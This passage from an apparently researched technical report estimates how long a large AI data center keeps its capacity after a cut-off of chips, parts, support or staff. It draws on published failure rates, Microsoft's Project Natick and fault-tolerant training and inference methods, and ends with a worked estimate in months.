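On average, 2% of IBM's servers crashed each month, or 20 per 1,000, which is close to this total. The agreement is partly luck, since the clusters differ and IBM's count includes whole GPU boards. At the rate of IBM's worst month, it would be 50 per 1,000, but 20 is a reasonable planning figure, and about nine of the 20 would use up a part. Fan changes would add another 33 a month at the rate assumed for the stockpile, but a server can normally run for a while with one dead fan.

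At 20 fixes per 1,000 servers a month, a site with 12,500 servers holding 100,000 GPUs needs 250 fixes a month, or about eight a day. If each fix takes two attempts of two hours, and each fan change takes half an hour, the total is about 1,200 hours a month, which is full-time work for eight people. Sites employ many more technicians because they need cover at night and are usually installing new machines. Data Center Dynamics reported that Abilene had at least 35 open technician posts, plus several for nights, in its first year of construction. A site that has stopped growing could lose most of its technicians and still keep up with repairs.

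### How fast a backlog grows

The average number of servers waiting for repair equals the number that fail each day multiplied by the average number of days each one is out. With eight failures a day and two days per repair, 16 of the 12,500 servers are out, or 0.13%. If repairs took two weeks, 0.9% would be out. Wen and colleagues say that machines already wait longer for a technician than for the tests, so much of the delay in a normal repair is queueing. A cut-off site could let the queue grow considerably without losing much capacity.

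A site loses working servers when they break faster than technicians can repair them. If technicians completed only half of the 250 repairs needed each month, another 1% of servers would stop each month, and a tenth would be out after ten months. If everyone left, a tenth would be out after about five months.

An empty site is also exposed to faults that one person could fix in minutes, such as a breaker that needs resetting by hand. The survey by Donnellan and colleagues implies about 0.23 outages per operator per year, which would give a site roughly a 10% chance of an outage in its first five months without staff. The risk may be lower in an empty building because people cause some outages, but each outage could last until somebody came back.

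### Project Natick

The best-known test of running servers without staff is Microsoft's Project Natick. In June 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed steel tube, about the size of a shipping container, to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 36 metres down. It held 12 racks with 864 ordinary servers, drew 240 kilowatts and used seawater for cooling. Microsoft designed it to run for up to five years without maintenance and filled it with dry nitrogen, which corrodes metal less than the oxygen in air. Microsoft raised it in July 2020.

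Six of 855 servers failed underwater in just over 25 months, compared with eight of 135 similar servers in an ordinary data center, Data Center Dynamics reports. The annual failure rates are 0.33% and 2.8%, so the land servers failed about eight times as often. (The counts vary slightly. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* gives eight failures out of 864 underwater, and it is unclear why.)

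The difference in failure rates is probably real. If both groups had the same true rate, the chance of eight or more of the 14 failures occurring among the 135 land servers would be less than 1 in 5,000. But with so few failures, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 2.5 to 30.

The reason for the difference is also uncertain. In 2020 Microsoft named two likely causes, the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping components, but called them hypotheses. The steady temperature underwater may have helped too. The experiment changed all three at once, so it can't separate their effects. A land site whose staff left would benefit only from nobody bumping the equipment, which would still be exposed to oxygen, humidity and dust.

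Repairs cause some faults in AI clusters, such as disturbed network links and coolant leaks. If leaving a site alone made its servers eight times as reliable, IBM's server failure rate of 2% a month would fall to 0.25%, and an unstaffed site would lose a tenth of its servers in three and a half years instead of five months.

Natick, Microsoft's sealed underwater data center, would be a poor guide to how modern AI racks would fare without staff. Its servers drew about 280 watts each, while a four-GPU server in a GB200 rack draws about 6,700. The modern server also depends on liquid coolant, far more high-speed links and the rest of its rack. Natick's operators could take a failed server offline while the others kept running. They also chose and tested everything before sealing the tube, whereas an ordinary site would lose its staff with repairs half finished.

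Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who ran the company's data centers, told Data Center Dynamics that it had worked but that she was not building any more underwater sites.

### Unstaffed sites on land and in orbit

Many small computing sites, such as cabinets beside mobile phone masts, already run without staff. Their owners accept that a failed machine may stay off for days, because another site can take over its work and a technician can drive out when there is enough to fix. Large data centers can also run "lights out", with nobody normally in the computer rooms. *Architecture for Modular Data Centers*, a 2006 proposal to build data centers out of shipping containers, points out that once software handles routine administration, the remaining jobs are physical, such as installation, repair and replacement. The containers were meant to need as few of these jobs as possible.

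Data centers in space would have to run permanently without staff on site, and at least some of their designers don't expect reliable hardware alone to be enough. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes a one-megawatt cluster that robots would keep repairing. It would carry a complete spare 100-kilowatt unit, a reserve of about 10%, similar to the one IBM keeps on the ground. Each unit would have at least four cooling loops that operators can shut off separately, so a leak in one doesn't stop the others. The cluster would also keep 2 to 2.5 tonnes of parts in stock.

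A cautious version of the plan allows for 323 to 349 service operations a year for a single megawatt, or nearly one a day. The 100,000-GPU site on the ground would need about ten server repairs per megawatt a year, not counting fans. Much of the difference must come from the plan's harsher conditions and its planned replacement of hardware, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how often GPUs break on Earth. But it does show that these engineers expect a data center to need frequent servicing.

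### Software that finds the fault

Diagnosis is often the scarcest part of a technician's skill, and software is taking over much of it. Wen and colleagues tested Google's HardwareDx in live use by randomly assigning half of a group of machines to it and leaving the rest on the old hand-written rules. HardwareDx cut H100 repair time by 18.3%, but the test covered only 225 repairs and the standard error was 7.6 percentage points, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 3% to 33%. In a larger test of 2,567 repairs of TPU machines, repair time fell by 16.1%, with less uncertainty.

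A site short of experts would gain more from the improvement in automatic diagnosis. The share of H100 faults that software could diagnose automatically rose from 83% to 94%. At 250 faults a month, that would leave about 15 for experts, compared with about 42 under the old rules. On the newer TPU machines, the share rose from 73% to 83%, which leaves a larger share for people to diagnose.

Good diagnosis also saves parts. In 76% of cases where a server lost contact with two or more GPUs, HardwareDx pointed to the PCIe connections, which link the GPUs to the rest of the server and which several GPUs may share. It recommended GPU repairs in only 8.5%. An inexperienced technician would naturally suspect the GPUs, and replacing two of them when the fault was in the connections would use up two of the most expensive parts in the storeroom without fixing the server.

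HardwareDx diagnoses hardware faults accurately, but a technician still has to reseat or replace the part. If the site lost its staff, the system would keep diagnosing faults, and the unrepaired ones would accumulate.

### Robots and people with earpieces

Robots do some physical work in data centers. Robot arms have fetched tapes in storage libraries for decades, and a few operators send wheeled or four-legged robots with cameras around their halls. Repairing a server is harder because it involves stiff connectors, thin fibres and heavy trays packed close together. In 2024 Walsh said Microsoft was interested in robots mainly for moving heavy servers, and added that "we need people".

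Robots have improved since then, but the 2026 orbital plan still lists dependable service robots among the technologies that engineers need to develop, along with reusable connectors for robots and robots that can rescue other robots. Humanoid robots would fit into halls built for people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, agree that companies already make such robots but that they aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is their intelligence, which is improving quickly, while Lee puts more weight on clumsy hands and frequent breakdowns. Robots that often broke down would add to a cut-off site's need for spare parts.

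Cotra also raises the simpler possibility that an AI could direct people without special training who wear cameras and earpieces. Lee expects this to be feasible a decade or more before robots can do everything people can. Server repair suits this arrangement well because most tickets are short, the tests show whether a repair worked, and a mistake usually affects only one server. If newcomers took three times as long as trained technicians, the 100,000-GPU site would need about 24 newcomers instead of eight technicians.

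Guiding newcomers through an earpiece is much riskier for electrical work. Someone who opens the wrong high-voltage cabinet may be killed before they can be warned. Refrigerant repairs and soldering also require hands-on practice. A site could therefore replace most of its server technicians within weeks but should try hard to keep its electricians.

### Empty stores or empty halls

A site lasts longer with technicians but no parts than with parts but no technicians. The table compares the two for servers alone, at 20 faults per 1,000 servers a month, assuming that power and cooling continue and the site has no spare servers. "Ideal salvage" means the perfect cannibalization in the earlier example, where the site loses 4% of its servers a year to fan failures.

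| Situation | Servers lost | Time until 10% are out |
|---|---|---|
| Full stores, no staff | 2% a month | 5 months |
| Empty stores, full staff, no salvage | 0.9% a month | 12 months |
| Empty stores, full staff, ideal salvage | 4% a year | 2 years 8 months |

Real salvage would fall between the last two rows. Having staff helps because many faults need only cleaning or reseating, and every dead server contains good parts. This advantage grows with time because staff also keep the cooling running. A hall that nobody services might start to lose cooling after about 18 months, or after four months if its pipes are new and dirty.

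Suppliers can't easily cause the worst case in the table. They can refuse to ship parts, but they can't withdraw technicians who work for the owner and live nearby. Oracle, for example, requires its Abilene technicians to live within 50 miles of the site. Contractors are easier to withdraw, but an owner who expected a cut-off could hire the most important ones directly. Even hiring eight technicians to take over all the server repair would add little to the cost of a site whose computers cost billions.

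## Why large training runs suffer before everyday use of models does

A few servers waiting for repair hardly reduce a large site's capacity, but any one of them could have stopped a site-wide training job when it failed. Such failures disrupt everyday use of finished models, called inference, much less.

### Why one fault stops a training run

In each step of training, every GPU processes its own share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The GPUs then add up these changes, called gradients, and all make the same update. In synchronous training, the usual method, no GPU can begin the next step until every GPU has finished the current one, so a single slow GPU delays all the others and a single failed GPU stops them.

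To recover, operators swap out the faulty server, restart the job on every GPU and load the latest checkpoint. The job then has to repeat whatever it did after that checkpoint. Saving more often leaves less to repeat, but each save can pause training. A standard rule, the Young–Daly formula, puts the best interval between checkpoints at

√(2 × time to save × time between failures).

If each save pauses training for ten seconds and a failure occurs every 2.6 hours, saving about every seven minutes wastes the least time. The pauses then take up 2.3% of the time, and redoing lost work takes up another 2.3%. Systems that save in the background avoid most of the pauses.

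### Why size hurts twice

If servers fail independently, a job on twice as many servers fails twice as often:

time between failures = 1 / (number of servers × failures per server per day).

In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) checked this against 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with a combined 24,000 A100 GPUs. Jobs on eight GPUs averaged 47.7 days between failures, while jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours. The larger jobs used 128 times as many GPUs and failed about 145 times as often. The formula matched the records for jobs of up to about 4,000 GPUs.

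If every failure stops all work until the job recovers, the useful share of time is roughly

(time between failures − recovery time) / time between failures.

This is slightly optimistic, because it leaves out the work that the job has to repeat.

Recovery also takes longer in a larger job. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Meta's GPUs took 17 seconds to set up their connections in a 16,000-GPU job and about 200 seconds in a 98,000-GPU job. The first step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. Finding a replacement server can take another five minutes unless the operator keeps some on standby. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to ten minutes, which leaves as little as 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training.

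Synchronous training stops working altogether beyond a certain size. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) projects that a job on 600,000 GPUs would fail every five minutes and might need over an hour to restart.

### Where the 18 minutes may come from

Meta measured much better results on a smaller, recurring job that used about 32,000 GPUs. It was interrupted 2.3 times per 1,000 servers per day, or once every 2.6 hours overall, and did useful work 95–97% of the time. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The top cause was the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, at 22.9%, followed by devices on the servers' PCIe connections, at 18%. Some of those devices were drives that a firmware bug had switched to read-only mode.

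Scaling that rate up to the 98,304 GPUs in Meta's largest test gives a failure every 51 minutes, not the 18 minutes Meta reports. Meta describes the 18-minute figure as an estimate in one part of its paper and as production data in another, and doesn't show how it was derived. It may rest on an older rate. The busier of the two clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, and at that rate 98,304 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would have a failure every 18.0 minutes. Meta's paper doesn't cite that study, though, so the match could be a coincidence. Failures may also have been more frequent in the cluster used for Meta's largest test, which spans several buildings.

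The choice of rate makes a large difference. The table is based on a ten-minute recovery. Its last column is for a newer Meta method that lets most GPUs keep working during recovery.

| Source of the failure rate | Failures per 1,000 servers per day | Time between failures at 98,304 GPUs | Useful time, synchronous | Useful time, newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 51 minutes | 80% | 93% |
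| Llama 3, as rounded by Lee and colleagues | 4 | 29 minutes | 66% | 88% |
| Meta's busier research cluster | 6.5 | 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |

So 44% is pessimistic for a cluster that runs as reliably as Meta's 32,000-GPU job did. But on the busier research cluster, the monthly average failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 within a year. At 17.5, a job on 98,304 GPUs would fail every seven minutes, before it had finished recovering from the previous failure.

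### Letting the healthy GPUs continue

Meta's newer method splits the job into replicas, each a group of GPUs that holds a complete copy of the model. The test on 98,304 H100s used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs in four buildings. The replicas still combine their gradients after every step, but when a GPU fails, only its own replica restarts and the other 11 keep training. The restarted replica copies the latest weights from a working one while the others compute a step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, so the shared update leaves all 12 replicas with the same weights.

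By Meta's calculation, each failure then stops the whole job for three minutes instead of ten, and 11 of the 12 replicas work through the other seven. Useful time rises to

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%.

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, but only 11/12 gives 80%.)

The 80% depends on fixes that Meta hadn't yet tested at full scale. In Meta's only full-scale test, which was short, the job stopped for about three minutes when a replica failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined, which would give about 72%. Half of the three minutes came from a bug and from software that smooths the site's power demand, and Meta's engineers have since found fixes for both. They also trained small models on 256 GPUs to see whether missing replicas make the finished model worse, and saw no clear difference, even with three replicas missing for thousands of steps.

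Google has used a similar method for a full production run. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the model's training several times an hour. Training continued on the remaining groups of chips, so each interruption lasted tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. Training then ran at about 97% of full speed until the missing group recovered. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. An older technique, keeping extra copies of the model's state in memory, raised useful time in an earlier run from 85% to 97%, according to *Gemini* (2023).

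Google researchers have loosened the synchronization further. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), groups of chips train separately and exchange their changes in the background, without waiting for a group that is slow or missing. The paper simulates 1.2 million chips that each have one interruption a year, about ten times the rate per chip in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Eight such groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a synchronous job that can continue with fewer chips after a failure and 27% for one that can't. The finished models were about as good as those trained synchronously, though the largest had only nine billion weights. The method also worked with two generations of chip in one job, so it would suit an aging site where some machines run more slowly than others.

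### Interruptions and shrinkage

After a cut-off, software can keep handling interruptions as long as there is a spare to replace each server that stays down. Once the spares are gone, every permanent failure shrinks the largest job the site can run.

Suppose Meta's 12-replica job had no spare servers at the start. The first permanent failure would leave one replica incomplete. Operators could disband it, which would cost the job a twelfth of its speed, and use its 1,023 working servers as spares for the other 11. If 1% of GPUs died each year and each dead GPU took its whole server out of use, those spares would last about 13 months. If 2% of servers crashed each month, as at IBM, and nobody repaired them, they would last about four months. The job would then drop to ten replicas. (This assumes that a spare in one building can replace a server in another, which would slow communication within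 a replica unless technicians moved the server.)

Some systems are built with this kind of reserve. Google's Ironwood system has 144 blocks of 64 chips, which optical switches can join in any combination. Jouppi and colleagues note that it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 blocks left as spares.

Losing GPUs slows training but rarely makes it impossible. If speed is proportional to the number of GPUs, a job that takes 100 days on 100,000 GPUs takes 111 days on 90,000 and 200 days on 50,000. The real delay can be shorter, because a job on fewer GPUs fails less often. If a synchronous job on 98,304 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to recover, it does as much work as about 43,700 GPUs that never fail. If a tenth of the GPUs died, failures would come every 20 minutes, useful time would rise to 50%, and the remaining 88,474 would do as much work as about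 44,200 that never fail, so training would not slow down. If the full job failed only every 51 minutes, losing a tenth of the GPUs would slow training by about 8%.

To restart a training job on fewer GPUs, a company needs a checkpoint that they can load. Software normally divides a checkpoint to match one arrangement of GPUs, but Lee and colleagues describe a format that can be loaded onto a different one. The remaining GPUs also need enough memory for the model, its gradients and the other data that each update uses. In Meta's test, every replica could hold all of that, so the job had enough memory to continue on a single replica. It would then have taken about 12 times as long, which is probably too slow for a company competing with rivals.

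Large jobs fail less often when operators keep unreliable servers out of them, as on Titan. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 servers that kept causing failures, less than 2% of either cluster. Removing them reduced the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%. Such servers could still run inference.

### Inference loses one copy at a time

To serve a model to users, operators run many copies of it and send each request to one of them. The copies don't wait for each other. Suppose 98,304 GPUs run 12,288 copies of a model, with eight GPUs per copy, and there are 80 failures a day (one every 18 minutes) that each take ten minutes to fix. A synchronous training job on the same GPUs would be stopped 56% of the time. The inference copies would lose less than 0.01% of their total output, because each failure stops only one copy.

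For inference, the main question is how much capacity each permanent failure removes. When a model is too large for one GPU, operators often use tensor parallelism to split it across a server's eight GPUs. Standard serving software supports this only on two, four or eight GPUs, so a server with seven working GPUs can use only four. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes software that uses all seven.

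The work is hard to divide evenly among seven GPUs. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models FailSafe was tested on, performs part of its calculation in eight equal blocks, so one GPU would get two blocks and the other six would wait for it. FailSafe gives each GPU one block and a copy of the eighth, which each GPU runs for different users' requests. It also backs up the intermediate results for each request in the server's ordinary memory. This backup and faster reloading of weights cut recovery time from 22 seconds to 0.12.

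Xu and colleagues replayed a record of real changes in cloud GPU availability, using one eight-GPU server to represent eight such servers. FailSafe delivered 95% of the output expected from the number of surviving GPUs for Llama 3.1 70B, and 92% for a larger model, Mixtral 8x22B.

Memory determines the fewest GPUs a model can run on. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the H100s in the test had 80 gigabytes each. Two could hold the weights but would have too little room left for users' requests, so the model needs at least three. Mixtral needs five. If one GPU failed, standard software would fall back to four, and the server could no longer run Mixtral.

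If 1% of GPUs fail each year and none are repaired, 21% of eight-GPU servers have a dead GPU after three years. With standard software, a site would then have lost about 21% of its output running Mixtral, or about 11% running Llama. With FailSafe, it would probably have lost 3–5% with either model.

### Models spread over hundreds of chips

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each word. Operators can spread the experts over many chips. Li and colleagues cite a figure of at least 320 GPUs for the answer-generating stage of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. According to *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026), many serving systems shut down and restart the whole job when one worker process fails.

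Even if each of the 80 daily failures stopped 320 GPUs for ten minutes, a site with 98,304 GPUs would lose only about 0.2% of its output. But at a small site running a single copy of the model, every failure would cut off all users.

Li and colleagues' method, ReviveMoE, removes a dead chip from a running copy of a model without restarting it. It is designed for cases where the chip may never come back, as after a parts cut-off. In a test with DeepSeek V3 on 80 Huawei chips, recovery took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 for a restart. Recovery is this fast only if engineers have already compiled a version of the program for one chip fewer, because compiling it after the failure would take almost 13 minutes.

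The copy also has to make up for the dead chip's experts, which it can do in three ways:

- It can use duplicates on other chips, which operators often keep to balance the load.
- It can give up one of the chips that do other, duplicated work and load the missing experts onto it from disk. Recovery then takes about 53 seconds.
- It can run without the missing experts.

The last option works only for small losses. With the most-used 1/32 of experts missing, DeepSeek V3's average score on ten tests fell only from 68.3% to 68.1%. With half missing, the average fell to 54%, and the score on a school mathematics test fell from 64% to 11%. ReviveMoE also handles only single-chip failures, so it wouldn't help if a whole server or switch failed. *Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (2026) describes a similar system that also lets repaired chips rejoin. It reduces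 normal speed by at most 4.4% while nothing is broken.

Li and colleagues ran the same model on 80 chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, so 320 GPUs is not a hard minimum. At one byte per weight, 11 such chips could just hold the weights, with almost no memory left for users' requests. Spreading the model over more chips lets operators serve more requests at once. A site that was losing chips could therefore run its models on fewer of them and serve fewer people long before it had to withdraw a model.

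### Reinforcement learning and research

Reinforcement learning combines inference and training. The model uses inference to write many answers to set problems, and a grading system scores them. Training, which is usually synchronous, then updates the weights to make the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a failed answer-writing machine can restart in under a minute because it only has to reload the weights, while the training part has to go back to a checkpoint or continue on fewer machines. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes software that restarts only the part that failed and keeps the answers already written. *Belayer* (2026) describes a way to resume half-written answers on a standby process. After a cut-off, the answer-writing part could shrink one machine or one copy at a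 time, and operators could use some of its machines to replace those that failed in the training part.

Most AI research experiments are small. In the clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, over 90% of jobs used less than one full server, but they took less than 10% of GPU time. On the busier cluster, jobs on 256 or more GPUs took over 66% of GPU time. Hardware failures there affected 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 19% of running time. A site that had lost a tenth of its servers could still run almost every experiment at full size, though researchers would wait longer.

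Smaller jobs might wait longer than the lost capacity alone would suggest, because large jobs usually have priority. One job on 1,024 GPUs at Meta failed and restarted 35 times, pushing other jobs off their machines 548 times. A site with no spare servers would need to limit how often a failing job could displace others.

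## Putting the parts together: a worked estimate in months

A site's endurance depends on how the losses in its chips, servers, cooling and power combine. An estimate takes five steps:

1. Choose the grade of cut-off and the share of output that counts as still working.
2. List the subsystems that output depends on: accelerators, other server and network parts, cooling and power.
3. Give each one a stock of spares and a survival curve.
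4. Check that the remaining staff can do the repairs that the curves assume. If they can't, raise the loss rates.
5. Combine the curves and find the month in which output falls below the threshold.

### Multiply the gradual losses, take the earliest stop

When losses are gradual and independent, the surviving shares multiply. If 98% of GPUs work and 92% of the servers around them work, output is 98% × 92%, or about 90%. NIST calls this a series model and gives the equivalent rule of adding failure rates.

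If losing any one subsystem stops the whole site, the site runs only until the first of them fails. A site with evaporative cooling towers and no water stops within hours or days, even if its servers could have run for years. Taking the earliest of several typical failure times overestimates how long the site will run. If two faults could each stop a site, and each has a 50% chance of happening by month 36, there is a 50% chance that at least one has happened by month 18, assuming constant rates. It is safer to add the two rates and calculate the time from the total.

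If every working part in a broken machine could be reused, the scarcest essential part would limit output, and the survival rates would no longer be multiplied together. With 95% of GPUs and 95% of power supplies still working, output would be about 95% instead of 90%.

Redundant equipment, such as six coolant distribution units (CDUs) in a hall that needs five, requires its own formula. The result also depends on whether the spare is running. In an example from NIST, a space probe's computer has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission. Adding a second computer that stays off until the first one fails raises the chance of having a working computer for the whole mission to 81%. With both running from the start, the chance would be about 70%.

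### The example site

The site has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 eight-GPU servers, with liquid cooling, dry coolers and grid power. The rest of its description is assumed:

- The GPUs are two years old at the cut-off.
- Another 375 servers, or 3% extra, run as spares.
- Each hall has six CDUs, any five of which can cool it at full load, and its coolant loop has run for over a year.
- The storeroom holds three years of filters, coolant and pump parts, and a spare transformer is already connected.
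- While there are staff, they regroup working GPUs, so a dead GPU costs the output of one GPU and not of a whole server.

"Low" and "high" in the table refer to endurance, so the low column has the highest failure rates.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random GPU deaths | 3% a year | 1% | 0.4% | Range from Delta; 1% assumed |
| Wear-out age of GPUs | 7 years | 10 | 15 | Assumed |
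| Servers lost to other failed parts, after salvage | 7% a year | 4% | 2% | Assumed |
| Servers lost to faults that staff can't diagnose alone | 4% a year | 1% | 0.4% | Assumed |
| Servers lost when nobody is on site | 5% a month | 2% | 1% | IBM's worst and average months; 1% assumed |
| Outages that stop an empty site | 0.46 a year | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.23 from a survey of operators; others assumed |
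| Time until cooling supplies run out | 18 months | 36 | 72 | Assumed |
| CDU breakdowns once supplies run out | 40% a year | 20% | 10% | Assumed |

The 7% for other parts is roughly what the site would lose with no salvage, and the 4% is the rate at which fans fail. The figures for undiagnosed faults assume that 17% of faults need an expert, and that all, a quarter or a tenth of those remain unsolved without the manufacturer's help.

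The wear-out age needs more explanation. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* writes the bathtub curve as a sum of three terms, in which wear-out grows as a power of the part's age. The example leaves out early failures, because the GPUs are two years old. For wear-out it uses a Weibull curve, a standard choice in reliability work, in which the share of GPUs that haven't worn out by age *a* is

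e^(−(*a*/*W*)⁴).

*W* is the wear-out age, by which 63% of GPUs have worn out. The power of four is an assumption. With *W* at 10 years, the total GPU failure rate is 1.3% a year at age two, about 10% at age six and 30% at age nine. Wear-out alone would leave 58% of GPUs working after six years in the low case, 88% in the central case and 97% in the high case. On Titan, more than 60% of GPUs in the worst positions and more than 90% in the best survived to that age.

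Output after *t* years, as a share of the starting level, is then

1.03 × e^(−*rt*) × e^(−[((2+*t*)/*W*)⁴ − (2/*W*)⁴]).

The 1.03 represents the spare servers, so any result above 1 means full output with reserve left. The rate *r* is the sum of the constant loss rates that apply. In the central case it is 1% a year after a chip cut-off, 5% after a parts cut-off and 6% after a support cut-off. After a staff cut-off it is just IBM's 2% a month, or 24% a year, because that figure already includes the other causes.

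For example, two years after a parts cut-off:

- 98.0% of GPUs have escaped random failure.
- 97.6% have escaped wear-out since the cut-off.
- 92.3% of servers have escaped other failures that salvage can't make good.

Multiplying these shares gives 88.3%, and the spare servers raise output to 91%. It falls below 90% two months later.

### The estimate

Endurance is in months, in the order low / central / high.

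| Grade of cut-off | To 90% of capacity | To 50% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 22 / 44 / 79 | 50 / 84 / 139 |
| Parts | 13 / 26 / 52 | 42 / 73 / 125 |
| Support | 10 / 23 / 47 | 38 / 70 / 122 |
| Staff | 3 / 7 / 13 | 14 / 34 / 66 |

The low figure combines all the bad inputs and the high figure all the good ones, so the truth is more likely to lie near the middle than at either end. None of the figures includes the risk of a defect that disables many machines at once. That omission matters most for a support cut-off. Without such a defect, the site would keep working for only about three months less after a support cut-off than after a parts cut-off.

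The site has far more than the eight or so technicians it needs for server repairs, so staff numbers don't limit output in the first three rows. Cooling doesn't limit output either, partly because failed servers produce no heat. In the central parts case, cooling supplies run out after 36 months, and by month 73 only about three of each hall's six CDUs still work. By then half the servers have failed, and three CDUs can cool the rest.

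Power matters mainly after a staff cut-off, when an outage could last until somebody came back. At 0.23 outages a year, the empty site has an 88% chance of reaching month 7 without an outage, but only a 53% chance of reaching month 34.

There is little published work to compare with these results. Epoch AI models how the world's stock of Nvidia chips shrinks as chips fail, using lifespans that follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5. It also tests means of three and nine years. Applying those lifespans to the example site after a chip cut-off gives much shorter times, except with the nine-year mean:

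| Mean GPU lifespan | Months to 90% | Months to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5 | 18 |
| 5 years | 17 | 37 |
| 9 years | 63 | 85 |
| Central case of the example | 44 | 84 |

Epoch AI took its three-year and nine-year means from failures on Titan and in Meta's Llama 3 run. It notes that not all of those failures were fatal, so the true lifespans are probably longer. Converting a failure rate into a mean lifespan also changes the predicted timing of failures. At the Llama 3 rate, about a tenth of GPUs would fail in the first year, while a bell curve centred on nine years has almost none failing before year five.

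The assumed lifespan hardly affected Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the total stock of chips was growing. The estimate was 2.3-fold a year with all three lifespans, because additions far exceeded losses. Epoch AI's newer chip sales estimates leave out failures and retirements. But for a fleet that receives no new chips, the assumed lifespan largely determines how long the fleet is estimated to last.

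### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows how many months capacity takes to fall to 90% when one main input is halved or doubled and the others stay at their central values. The result for the halved input comes first.

| Input | Chips | Parts | Support | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 44 | 26 | 23 | 7 |
| Wear-out age | 13 / 93 | 11 / 32 | 10 / 27 | 5 / 7 |
| Random GPU deaths | 46 / 38 | 27 / 23 | 24 / 20 | – |
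| Other failed parts | – | 34 / 16 | 29 / 15 | – |
| Undiagnosed faults | – | – | 24 / 20 | – |
| Servers lost with nobody on site | – | – | – | 13 / 3 |
| Number of spare servers | 41 / 47 | 23 / 30 | 21 / 27 | 6 / 8 |

After a chip cut-off, the estimate depends most on the wear-out age. The wear-out age also produces the widest range of estimates after a parts or support cut-off, though mostly by lowering them. If GPUs last longer than expected, other server parts become the limit, and better salvage would then help more than better chips. After a staff cut-off, the estimate depends most on the rate at which unattended servers drop out. At the 50% level, the outage rate matters about as much, since doubling either rate reduces the central estimate from 34 months to 18.

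The wear-out age also has the weakest evidence of any input, because H100 and Blackwell chips are too new for anyone to have observed how they age over many years. The rate of random, permanent GPU failures is better known but has little effect on the estimate. Doubling the number of spare servers, which would cost another $225 million at the price used earlier, adds only about four months in most cases.

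Changing one input at a time can miss interactions, such as a queue for repairs that grows just as the spares run out. A simulation can capture these by following each server through failure, repair and return. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes a simulator of this kind and applies it to a training job that needs 4,096 servers. Most of the inputs tested, including repair times and repair success rates, had little effect on training time. The main exceptions were the time to restart the job after a failure and the wait for a spare server.

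The inputs are hypothetical, and the result depends on repairs continuing. At the default settings, at least 41 servers fail each day, and about a fifth of them need a technician. If the technicians left, the 264 servers in reserve would run out in about a month. A sensitivity check on a normally supplied site can therefore show little effect from the inputs that matter most after a cut-off.

### How estimates go wrong

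**Counting interruptions as dead chips** would reduce the central estimate for a chip cut-off from 44 months to 16, because it would replace the 1% annual failure rate with the 9% implied by Llama 3's stopped jobs. Cui and colleagues found that GPU errors on the Delta supercomputer wasted only 320 GPU-hours in total, and that the longest-lasting 5% of errors accounted for 91% of that. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of Titan's records, avoids counting the same GPU twice by using only the time to each GPU's first failure.

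**Assuming that failures are independent.** If a hall's six CDUs fail independently, each at a rate of 20% a year, and nobody repairs them, the chance of losing all six within a year is about 1 in 28,000. The beta-factor model, a simple method from nuclear safety, assigns a share of each unit's failures to common causes, which make every unit in the group fail (PTC, *Beta Factor Model*). If a tenth of CDU failures have a common cause, such as bad coolant or a faulty controller update, the chance of losing all six rises to about 1 in 50.

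Servers can be lost just as abruptly. Suppose that a year after a support cut-off, a firmware bug or a contaminated coolant loop permanently disables a fifth of them. Output would then fall below 90% after 12 months instead of 23, and below 50% after 58 months instead of 70. A bad batch of parts would reduce output more gradually. If GPUs began to fail at the peak rate recorded on Titan a year after a parts cut-off, output would fall below 90% in month 15 instead of month 26.

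Averaging makes this risk look small. If such a bug has a 5% chance of striking each year and disables a fifth of the servers, it adds 1% a year to the expected loss, which shortens the central support estimate by only two or three months. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* argues that a rate for such events is of little use without the share of capacity affected and the time to recover. It recommends installing new software on a few machines first, which limits how many machines a bug reaches, though it doesn't make a bug less likely.

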